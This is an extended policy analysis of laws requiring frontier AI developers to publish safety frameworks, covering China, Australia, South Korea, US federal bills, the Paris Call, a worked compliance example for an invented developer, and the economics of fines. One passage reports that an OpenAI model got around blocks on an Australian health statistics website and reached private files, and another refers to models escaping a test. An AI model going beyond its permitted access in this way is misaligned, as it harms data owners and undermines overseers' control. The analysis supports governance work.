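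Zhang, Kodama and their co-authors, most of whom work at Chinese universities, want regulators to add that obligation. They recommend compulsory tests for catastrophic risks and a requirement that developers maintain frameworks. Chinese law divides emergency response into four phases, and they argue that frameworks fit the first two, prevention and monitoring. This argument is well chosen because it presents the duty as an extension of China's existing system instead of an import from California. The numerical limits in the 2025 standard also suggest that Chinese regulators would be more willing than California's legislators to set thresholds themselves. But a government that already requires companies to register their models might prefer confidential filing to publication. Foreign researchers and competitors would then learn as little as they do from documents filed in Brussels.

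### When foreign law reaches a Chinese developer

A Chinese company can be subject to the EU's AI Act without having an office in Europe. Article 2 covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and the Act's recitals list direct download as one way of placing a model on the market.

Obligations under the American laws depend on the developer's training compute and revenue. Suppose a Chinese start-up trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and lets anyone download it. The EU presumes that the model carries systemic risk, so open weights don't exempt the start-up from Article 55. Because it has not signed the Code of Practice, it must show compliance another way. In California the same model falls below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the start-up has no obligations. If its next model uses four times as much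 compute, the start-up becomes a frontier developer under California law, but it needs no framework until its revenue passes $500 million. Alibaba, which earns far more than that from its other businesses, would need one as soon as it trained such a model.

California's definitions depend on these figures, not on where the company has its headquarters. The state's courts would still need some connection between the company and California, such as customers there, to hear a case. Collecting a penalty from a company with no American assets would be even harder.

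Open weights weaken enforcement further. A regulator can tell a company to stop offering a model on its own service, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. A Californian business that downloads a Chinese model and adjusts it slightly doesn't seem to count as the model's developer. The model could therefore be widely used in California even though the state can't easily sue the only company that might have to publish a framework for it.

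### Australia and South Korea

Australia will probably be the next country to require a published framework. On 10 November 2026, its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate there. As EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists them, companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
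- manage serious risks from their models
- permit independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- comply with updated standards as the technology changes

Other accounts agree about the framework. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) describes a duty to "publicise and maintain" it. *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* (White) lists "ongoing" disclosures of frameworks among the requirements and links to the prime minister's release. "Ongoing" suggests that companies would also have to publish their revisions.

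The duties are not yet law. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* on the news site Auton AI News, says that there is no bill text and expects legislation in early 2027, although the headline implies that the duties are already law. EconoTimes reported that the government had set no date. The government plans to add the duties to the Australian Standards for AI, which Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced in July, in *AI in Australia's interests*, to deal with other matters, such as data centres. It has not said what a framework must contain or how large the penalties will be. It also has to decide which developers count as frontier companies, which it defines only as developers of the most technologically advanced models.

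The announcement followed a breach in which a framework might have made little difference. On 18 June, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around the blocks on a government health statistics website and reached private files. Albanese said it obtained no personal details. OpenAI told the government in September by writing to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). A duty to report incidents would have alerted Australia sooner than any published policy, and the government plans to impose both. The Australian package resembles the one Anthropic recommended to governments in June, which combines a framework with outside evaluation.

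None of the twenty companies that made the Seoul promise is Australian, so the new regulator would supervise almost entirely foreign companies. Anna-Maria Arabia, the chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, reportedly thinks the regulator will be effective only if Australia joins the supply chain for frontier AI, which means attracting training compute. She may be overstating the need for local compute, since California's duties apply to companies wherever they train. But a government has more influence over a company that has invested in its country, and OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre outside Sydney.

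South Korea co-hosted the summit where companies promised to publish their frameworks. Article 32 of its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers models above a set amount of training compute. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, maintain a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. But the article does not require them to publish a framework, though the South Korean company Naver does publish one.

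### Two bills in the US Congress

The federal bills matter even to countries that don't copy them, because most developers with published frameworks are American and Congress could override the state laws that now bind those developers. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft among legislators, which Politico published on 16 October.

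Both bills go beyond disclosure, and most of the debate has been about who evaluates models and who can stop them. The commentary has paid little attention to what a framework would have to contain. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the two:

| Subject | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Must meet standards and hold a licence | Can certify themselves |
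| Blocking a dangerous model | Easier for the government | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides those of California, New York and Illinois | Overrides the same laws, and stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |
| Child safety and some other state laws | Left in place | Left in place |

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that the draft also sets the same minimum scale of harm as California's law. California uses that minimum to define the risks a company must write about, while the draft would use it to limit when the government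 may act, so it would give much less protection there.

The draft contains weak versions of the outside evaluators and the blocking power that Anthropic recommended in June. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators without licences to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim does credit the draft with good security provisions and with ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research, which would improve on the FRONTIER Act.

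The override is the larger problem for an international minimum requirement. Stanciuc reports that the draft would displace state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and the duty to publish a framework is a public disclosure rule. If Congress passed the override without an equally strong federal duty, it would weaken the legal requirement in the country where most frameworks come from. Even an equally strong federal duty would become a maximum, because states could no longer add requirements such as Illinois's audit. The draft also gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so any improvement would require another act of Congress.

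Neither text is final. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the override's wording was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. Transformer reported in December that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place but set no binding federal safety standards. If that version became law, California's requirement to publish a safety framework would probably stay in force, and Illinois could keep its audit requirement.

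### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, the day before the Australian announcement, President Emmanuel Macron hosted about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video. The meeting produced a declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose list of signatories has since changed. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and states that the text remains open to endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and omits Sakana AI, which is on the Canadian list.

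Britain had refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit, so its support is a change of position. But *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. South Korea and Australia do not appear on either list.

In the declaration, "framework" means one set of methods for everyone, whereas in the Seoul commitments it means a document that each company writes about itself. Policymakers, researchers and developers promise in the declaration to establish "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models", built on existing ones and supported by shared technical standards. The declaration cites the Seoul commitments approvingly but includes no call for companies to keep publishing what they promised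 there. It does not mention thresholds, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk.

Some of its promises would nonetheless make published frameworks more useful. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do, readers could compare companies' test results, which is often impossible today. Developers also commit to having ways to shut models down during training and internal use, the stages at which the OpenAI models got out of their test. They also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. This promise matters most in places that already have such standards, though it adds few new duties for a company like Mistral, which already has to comply with the AI Act.

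The promise about outside evaluation is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text adds "as appropriate" a few words later. The French campaign group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The declaration sets no deadline for publishing anything, so nobody will be able to check compliance as easily as the Midas Project did after the Seoul deadline.

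### How the duty could spread

The duty could reach more countries in several ways, and a government could combine them.

| Route | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied statutes | A legislature adopts another's text, as New York and Illinois did | Quick, and companies already know the duties | The copy brings the gaps with it |
| Market access | A company must publish a framework before it may do business in the country | Reaches foreign companies | Depends on how much the company wants the market, and works poorly for open weights |
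| Recognising one filing | A country accepts a framework prepared for another regulator | Costs companies and small regulators little | The country depends on someone else's rules and checking |
| Treaty | Governments agree on a common minimum and each puts it into law | Could bind countries whose own politics would not produce such a law | Needs the countries that host the developers |

So far, these requirements have spread fastest when governments have copied existing laws. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that California's law inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois within about a year. They think the questions it raises will still matter to governments that don't adopt the whole approach, because many will want confidence in a model's testing before they allow its use, or reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. But New York and Illinois share a country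 and legal system with California. Australia, the first government outside the United States to announce something similar, has borrowed the idea of a published framework but apparently not the text of the law.

A country without developers of its own gains little by copying a statute unless it also makes the duty a condition of doing business there. The EU does this in effect, and Australia plans to. The duty can then spread without the agreement of the US or Chinese government. How well this works depends on how much a company wants to sell in the country, so it would work better for Australia than for Sierra Leone, which has signed the Paris Call but has far fewer customers.

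Recognition would suit a country like Sierra Leone. Its government could require every company offering a frontier model there to republish whatever framework it has published under a named foreign law. A small office could administer this rule, since it would only have to check that the document existed. The office could not check a confidential filing like the EU's unless the company or the AI Office shared a copy.

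A treaty is the least likely route for now. The United States and China are home to most of the leading developers, and neither has signed even the non-binding Paris Call. A treaty without them could still commit other countries to setting the same condition for market access. A company would then gain less by leaving one market for a more lenient one, and small countries would have more influence together than separately.

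### Whether companies would stay away

The usual objection to conditions on market access is that companies will release their models late or not at all where the rules are stricter. The best evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues, 2026), a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) study of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It compares each model's US release date with its release dates in Europe. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the models in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%.

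Despite the delays, few people lost access to the best model available. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest on a capabilities index at the time. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but software developers there could use the model from the first day.

Lidiard and colleagues identified 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law seems to have been the main regulatory cause, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced greater barriers than text models. The researchers found no strong evidence that any other law, including the AI Act, had caused a delay. They relied on public sources to infer the likely reasons, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator when its product wasn't ready, so 56 could be too high.

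Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. Lidiard and colleagues think this is probably because European regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If they are right, a government that adopts a framework duty can avoid some delay by explaining early what it expects. The EU's AI Office may find that difficult because its staff is small. Australia has not yet explained who is covered.

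The study can't show whether the AI Act will cause delays. The rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten of the months it covers, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. In the first five months of 2026, companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. They did restrict a few models to selected organisations, and American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two. Lidiard and colleagues suggest that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation. In Euronews (2026), Lidiard sensibly advised policymakers to be "calibrated" to the risk that rules will delay access, which is not an argument against having rules.

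A duty to publish a framework should cause less delay than data protection law did. It does not restrict the data a company may train on, and the largest American developers must write a framework for California anyway, so staying out of Australia or the EU would save them little work. The duties that accompany publication are more likely to slow a release. The EU's Code, for example, requires a company to hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, which will sometimes delay a release, as the drafters intended. Independent evaluation, which Australia also wants, takes time too.

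If a company left a market over such duties, the country would lose the product but still face some of the risk. The model that got into the Australian health website was a prototype that OpenAI was still training, and it could have got in even if OpenAI had no customers in Australia.

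## Whether one document could satisfy the EU, California and New York

From 1 January 2027, when New York's law takes effect, a large developer that offers a frontier model in the EU, California and New York will have to meet framework requirements in all three. If one document could satisfy them all, an international minimum based on their common requirements would add almost no work for that developer.

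Suppose an invented developer called Tarn has trained one new model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It earned $900 million last year, has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and plans to release the model in all three places on 15 March 2027. Its lawyers have to reconcile these rules:

| Subject | EU, under the Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations; the AI Office can add or exempt models | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | As California, if the model has some link to the state |
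| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year | As California |
| Risks | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and others the company finds | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes, loss of control, all above a set scale of harm | As California |
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached | Describe how the company defines and assesses them | As California, but "in detail" |
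| Criteria for accepting risk | State and justify them, with a safety margin | None | None |
| Mitigations | Describe what each tier requires | Describe how the company applies them | As California, but "in detail" |
| Internal use | Part of managing risk throughout the model's life | Describe how the company manages the risk, and send the state summaries | As California, but the state must agree to any schedule other than quarterly |
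| Outside evaluation | Normally required for each new model | Describe how the company uses third parties | As California, but "in detail" |
| Governance | Allocate four named responsibilities | Describe internal practices | As California, but "in detail" |
| Updating | Yearly review and a changelog | Yearly review; publish material changes with reasons within 30 days | As California |
| Who may read it | The AI Office gets the full text, the public sometimes a summary | Anyone, with redactions | As California; the state may also require companies to send it in |

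No rule in the table forbids what another requires, so Tarn can satisfy them all by following the strictest one in each row. OpenAI already has a single document for the EU and California. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a developer in Tarn's position. It marks whether each passage comes from the Code or from SB 53. When METR added the California passages in November 2025, it included a section on reporting risks from internal use, but the main headings barely changed.

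METR warns that the template may not fully comply, and some parts look doubtful. The template's tier for chemical and biological weapons starts at more than 100 deaths, while California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A model that could help someone kill 70 people would meet California's threshold but not the template's. The template also leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of its tiers, because dirty bombs kill relatively few people and nuclear material is extremely hard to get. Those reasons are reasonable, but the Code and California's definition both include these weapons, so Tarn would have to address them somewhere.

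Tarn can treat the two states almost as one. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, advises developers to reuse their California compliance work in New York. Gluck noticed that New York had changed "approaches" to "handles", but her comparison omits the addition of "in detail". New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each matter, while California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* does not use that phrase. METR (2026) concludes that New York requires a more detailed framework, while Davis Polk describes both laws as requiring detail. Tarn's safest course is to write its framework for New York and use the same text in California.

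The Code adds more work, starting with its measure on dividing responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published fifteen months after the Code, finds that this measure still needs clarifying and offers a checklist. The Code also recommends giving outside evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release, so Tarn's evaluators would need access by 15 February. Tarn must approve the framework by 1 March.

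### Manipulation

Suppose Tarn finds its model unusually persuasive. A political consultant could use it to hold private conversations with two million voters, each tailored to what that voter fears. California and New York would not count this as a catastrophic risk, because nobody would die and no property would be destroyed. Their definitions cover persuasion only if it leads to a listed harm on the listed scale, such as a model acting alone cheating people out of more than $1 billion in a single incident.

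Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four listed risks, so in Europe Tarn needs a measurable tier for persuasion and a way to test for it. It might ask volunteers to discuss a policy with either the model or a trained canvasser, then count how many had changed their minds a week later. The tier could start where the model persuaded twice as many people as the canvasser. But the Code's definition, as given in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, puts particular emphasis on people who don't realise they are being influenced, and volunteers know they are in a study. A more realistic test would mean manipulating people without their consent. The August 2025 version of METR's template suggests tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but leaves the one for manipulation blank. It does list safeguards, such as not training the model to secretly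 influence users' opinions and working with social media platforms that use the model.

Under this row, Tarn could have to carry out a study, add new safeguards and perhaps accept a delay in Europe, none of which the states require. It is unclear whether a state could enforce Tarn's promises about manipulation if Tarn put them in the common document. Both state laws define a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, which suggests that a state could not. But both laws also require a company to comply with its framework, and neither makes an exception for chapters the law doesn't require.

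### Deciding that a risk is acceptable

California and New York require Tarn to describe its thresholds and how it applies mitigations once it has test results. Tarn could meet this requirement with the invented hacking entry, even without the row on what happens if the safeguard isn't ready. A model that broke into five of ten networks would count as having the capability, and a filter would then restrict who could use it. Tarn would still have to describe how it reviews its safeguards before a release, but it wouldn't have to name a result that would stop the release.

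Under the Code, Tarn must fix its criteria for accepting the remaining risk in advance, and its safety margin must allow even for improvements to the model after the test. Suppose the outside team beats the filter after 190 hours, ten short of the 200 in the entry. If Tarn had promised the states only to "take the result into account", it could release the model there the next day. In Europe it would have to show that the remaining risk met the criteria it had already filed, with the safety margin included, and it probably couldn't. It would then have to improve the filter and assess the model again.

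Tarn would also have to justify the figure of 200. It might argue that few criminal groups would spend longer than that on one filter, and that its monitoring would catch those that did. It must then judge whether the model's risks are acceptable taken together, which it can't do by checking thresholds one at a time.

CSET says that setting the criteria in advance stops a company from adjusting the level of risk it accepts to suit a particular release. This is slightly optimistic, because Tarn can revise its framework at any time, provided it tells the AI Office.

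New York's legislators came close to the same idea in the findings that introduce their Act, where they write that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". But they did not go on to require developers to hold back a dangerous model.

A common document could therefore bind Tarn more tightly than separate ones would. If Tarn includes its European criteria in the framework it publishes for California, the Attorney General could sue it for releasing a model that fails them, even though California does not require any criteria. Fine recommends in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* that companies subject to both laws run one integrated programme. That makes sense for staff and testing, but a cautious lawyer might still advise Tarn to write two frameworks and keep the criteria in the European one. Even this might not work, because California's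 definition of a framework covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so the Attorney General could argue that the European document is part of the framework Tarn had to publish.

### Who reads which version

Tarn can write one text but needs two copies, a complete one for the AI Office and a redacted public one for the states. The public copy should also satisfy the EU's publication rule, which never requires more than a summary.

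Tarn then has to decide what to black out. It would probably remove the date when it expects to pass its next tier, a forecast that only the EU requires, and cite trade secrecy. It could also hide the layout of its ten test networks, since a future model might learn the answers. Hiding the five-out-of-ten figure would be harder to defend, because the figure would help an attacker very little and readers need it to tell whether Tarn has kept its promise.

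The EU's rule and the states' rule work better together than separately, because the AI Office can see everything that Tarn removed and outsiders can read most of the framework without depending on the AI Office. California's officials still wouldn't routinely see the redacted passages, but New York's might. The state's legislature allowed the new office to consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks. The permission to redact applies to documents that a company publishes, so the office could arguably ask for the full text.

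### Nine texts compared

In August 2026, CSIS compared nine texts: the Code, the Seoul commitments, Anthropic's 2025 proposal and six American state bills, including California's vetoed SB 1047. It found agreement on how to govern frontier models. All nine include a safety framework, risk assessment and mitigation, and some form of publication. All except Anthropic's proposal also include security measures. The texts differ on which companies, models and risks they cover, and on how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

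Tarn's case only partly fits that division. The disagreement over manipulation is about what to govern, but the criteria for accepting risk concern how to govern, and they may be what delays Tarn's release. CSIS notes that the states have not agreed to forbid the release of a model whose risk is too high. There is also less agreement on publication than there appears to be, because CSIS treats the states' redacted frameworks and the Code's conditional summary as equivalent.

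CSIS thinks the texts are similar because they evolved together between late 2023 and 2025, and doubts that the cause was a "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread to other countries. Most of the state bills still use the compute threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which also became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were working on their own rules at about the same time. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired one of the Code's working groups. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another and helped write the California report on which SB 53 is based. Once SB 53 was final, the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly became more like it.

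If CSIS is right, some of the same people influenced several of the nine texts, so the texts are not independent judgements that frameworks are a good idea. Some of the state bills also share whole passages. This overlap should make it easier for Europe and the United States to agree on a common text, but it is weak evidence that other countries would accept one. CSIS found that voices from the Global South were conspicuously absent from the process.

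Some of the study's details are wrong or doubtful. CSIS dates the start of SB 53 to January 2027, a year too late, and gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, which METR correctly puts at 72 hours. CSIS also cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models were above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and about fifteen were between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. It infers that California's framework requirement would apply only to xAI and OpenAI. But in December 2025 Anthropic published a framework to comply with that law, so the estimates probably miss models whose developers don't disclose their training compute. They are a poor guide to how many companies an international minimum requirement would cover.

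### Two draft clauses

A clause that contained only what the EU, California and New York have in common would read roughly like this:

> A developer shall write and follow a framework if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and has yearly revenue above $500 million. The framework shall describe how the developer manages the risk of a single incident in which the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or loss of control. It shall cover thresholds, mitigations, security, outside evaluation, governance and internal use. The developer shall review the framework every year, record reasons for material changes, and publish at least a summary of the framework where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

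Taking the strictest rule on each subject gives a very different clause:

> A developer shall write and follow a framework for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or designated by the regulator, whatever the developer's revenue. The framework shall cover weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and any other large-scale risk the developer finds. For each of the four named risks, it shall set measurable tiers and the mitigations each tier requires. It shall justify in advance, with a safety margin, how the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The developer shall not develop, release or use a model unless its risks are acceptable by that standard. Independent evaluators shall test each new model. The developer shall assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and assuring this work. The developer shall give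 the regulator the full text of the framework within five business days and publish it, redacting only what is necessary and explaining the redactions.

The first clause does not require a developer to show its framework to anyone outside the company. The EU requires developers to give it to a regulator and the states require them to publish most of it, but these are different duties, so neither is part of the overlap. Under that clause, a developer that decided a summary wasn't necessary could keep the whole document to itself.

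It also leaves out any duty to stop. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026 and gave it only to vetted organisations. CSIS observes that no authority could have compelled that decision, and the first clause would not give any authority that power. The clause would not bind developers below the revenue threshold or those whose models used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It also omits manipulation, and it omits cyberattacks that a criminal gang directs step by step with a model's help, because the states count only attacks without meaningful human oversight.

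The second clause fills these gaps but would be much harder to agree on. New York's legislators have already given up a ban on releasing dangerous models. The lower compute threshold is also a problem. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's copy, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter say they wrote it for about five to fifteen companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years, and ask the Commission to update the threshold or find other ways to limit the duties to the most advanced models. Even the second clause would let Tarn set its own tiers if it could persuade the regulator that they kept the risk acceptable.

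An international minimum could use the first clause, with its last sentence replaced by California and New York's rule on publication. This would add no work for a company like Tarn, which already has to publish for California. The EU would have to make publication unconditional, which it has so far chosen not to do.

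## What must accompany publication to stop a race to the bottom

A clause that adds no work for Tarn would be easy to agree on, but it might not change what Tarn does. A race to the bottom ends only when companies no longer gain by weakening their safeguards. Governments faced a similar problem long before frontier AI, when they told food plants and chemical factories to write their own safety plans.

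### Rules that make companies plan

Governments usually regulate a danger by telling firms which equipment to use or by setting a result that firms must achieve. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes an alternative, in which the government requires each firm to analyse its own risks and write a plan for controlling them. A duty to write a frontier safety framework is a clear example of management-based regulation.

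Management-based regulation makes most sense when the government can't easily measure the result and can't name one method that suits the whole industry. Frontier AI meets the first condition, because measuring the result would mean waiting for catastrophes to happen. It meets the second only partly. The leading developers work in fairly similar ways, but their technology changes within months, so a test that suits all of them this year might be useless the next. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies the theory to AI in general and argues that fixed rules fit badly because AI has so many uses. That argument applies better to the thousands of companies that use AI than to the few that train frontier models.

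A plan changes little if the firm has no reason to carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is probably a firm that gains too little from safety to plan properly or to act on an expensive plan. The regulator of such a firm needs to see the data behind the plan and employ people who can tell whether the plan fits the data, or the firm will write whatever plan is cheapest. The regulator also needs to check what the firm did, because otherwise the expensive parts of the plan will be left undone.

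The leading AI developers wrote frameworks before any law required them, so they hardly need a push to plan. But a duty to follow the plan can make a firm plan less. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10% chance that a study of its processes will save it $1 million, so the study is worth $100,000 on average. If there is also a 10% chance that the study uncovers a danger that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix, the study loses the firm $100,000 on average, so the firm doesn't do it. An AI company could likewise decide not to test for risks that no law lists, which most frameworks already neglect.

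### Toxic chemicals and meat

The most encouraging precedent is from the 1990s, when fourteen American states required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemical releases. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 factories and found that those under planning laws cut their releases by more than the others did and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source.

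Massachusetts, one of the states with such a law, required factories to submit planning reports to the state and have an authorised planner certify each plan, but they didn't have to publish their plans or follow them. About 80% of the factories in one survey still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. However, the state was looking for reductions that made economic sense for the factory. Keeping a frontier model off the market for a month rarely saves its developer money, so these results probably overstate what planning alone would achieve in AI.

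Meat is a harder test, because much of the benefit of safe meat goes to people who can't trace an illness to a particular plant. In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to identify each point where they could control contamination, set a limit there, record their measurements and plan what to do if they exceeded the limit. The plants did not need approval for their plans, but inspectors could read them.

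When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, usually because the plant's analysis of hazards was incomplete. Inspectors were always on site but often lacked the expertise to judge a plan's design, and officials at the two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review every plan. Yet *Salmonella* became 10% to 60% less common, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after figures don't rule out other causes.

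The department also tested the meat for *Salmonella*, so it had some idea of how safe the meat was even where it couldn't judge the plans. A regulator can't test AI models for catastrophes in the same way, so it is more important to check whether companies follow their plans.

### What it costs to skip a safeguard

Suppose a company has a yearly turnover of $50 billion. Its framework commits it to a safeguard that isn't ready, and waiting for the safeguard would cost $300 million. If the company thinks only about money, it will compare that cost with the fine for going ahead without the safeguard, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

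SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If a safeguard would cause a delay that costs a company $300 million, the company would save $299 million by skipping the safeguard, even if it were certain to be fined for one violation. The state would have to prove 300 separate violations for the fines to equal the cost of the delay.

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion for this company. Waiting would cost the company $300 million, a fifth of that, so the fine deters it once the chance of paying exceeds 20%. If waiting cost $900 million, the chance would have to exceed 60%, and if it cost more than $1.5 billion, even a fine the company was sure to pay would not deter it. The AI Office may also impose less than the maximum. If the fine were $500 million, the chance would have to exceed 60% even when waiting cost only $300 million.

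The company pays a penalty only if someone notices the skipped safeguard, proves the breach and decides to act. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) expects that without outside verification, California may enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases. Even companies' incident reports to the state are exempt from public records laws, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

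The calculation so far leaves out reputation, staff pressure and liability. Suppose that exposure would cost the company another $1 billion because customers leave and researchers resign. In the EU, its total loss would be $2.5 billion, so a 12% chance of exposure and a fine would be enough to deter it. In California, the total would be just over $1 billion, so the chance would have to be about 30%. Nearly all of the deterrence there would come from reputation. Publication helps here because customers can't blame a company for breaking a promise they have never seen, but they also have to find out that the company broke it.

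A company may be liable for a disaster even if no one has compared its conduct with its framework. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance and frontier AI, finds little evidence that the major developers would be too poor to pay damages, though it warns that causation would be hard to prove when several AI agents cause harm together. The threat of liability is weaker when disaster is unlikely. If skipping the safeguard creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of $20 billion in damages, the expected cost is $20 million, a fifteenth of the cost of waiting. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made large developers liable for catastrophic harm, but SB 53 took another approach, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* explained.

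Competition raises the cost of delay. Suppose $200 million of the $300 million cost is business the company would lose to rivals. If every rival had to wait too, the delay would cost $100 million, and a 7% chance of the EU's maximum fine would be enough to outweigh it. This is the best economic argument for an international minimum, since a shared safeguard is cheaper for each company to keep. But a duty to follow one's own framework doesn't create a shared safeguard, because a rival that never promised the safeguard can release its model at once.

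### Why larger fines reward vaguer words

A company that is fined only for breaking its own promises can avoid the fine by promising less. Suppose the company can word its promise exactly or vaguely, and that if it skips the safeguard, it has a 40% chance of a fine under the exact wording and a 2% chance under the vague one. The table shows the cheapest choice for each size of fine, leaving out reputation and liability.

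| | Maximum fine of $1 million | Maximum fine of $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact promise | Skip the safeguard; expected fine $400,000 | Wait for the safeguard; cost $300 million |
| Vague promise | Skip the safeguard; expected fine $20,000 | Skip the safeguard; expected fine $30 million |
| Saving from vague wording | $380,000 | $270 million |

Rewriting the framework is worth $270 million to the company under the large fine, but hardly worth the legal fees under the small one. The large fine would make the company keep an exact promise, but would also give it a strong reason to replace that promise at the next revision.

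Privacy law has the same problem. Public Citizen's *What to do about privacy policies?* describes research by the law professor Christopher Bradley, who argues that a privacy policy restrains a company only if the wording is clear enough to bind the company even when interpreted in its favour. Company staff usually do the interpreting, as they did when OpenAI decided which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed.

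There is less evidence that fines have already made AI frameworks vaguer. Many were vague when they were still voluntary. xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty after SB 53 took effect, but California's fine is so small that it gave xAI little financial incentive to do so.

### Four ways to discourage vague promises

The most direct way to stop a race to the bottom is to require minimum content. If a law requires every framework to name the test result that stops a release, a company that writes "we may consider delaying" breaks the law as soon as it publishes. Anyone who reads the framework can see this violation, whereas only insiders can see that a company skipped a test, so most companies that write vague frameworks might be caught.

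Coglianese and Lazer warn that requirements can be too loose or too tight. Massachusetts asked factories to evaluate "appropriate" ways of reducing toxic chemicals, which left inspectors with little to enforce. The federal rules on chemical accidents require instructions for eight matters, from first start-up to emergency shutdown, without dictating their content. An AI law could similarly require companies to have a procedure for a model that escapes a test, but let them decide what the procedure is.

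Requiring minimum content makes companies' promises exact but not necessarily strict, since a company can still set its threshold at ten networks out of ten. Setting the threshold in law would solve this, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, so legislators would often be guessing at the right level.

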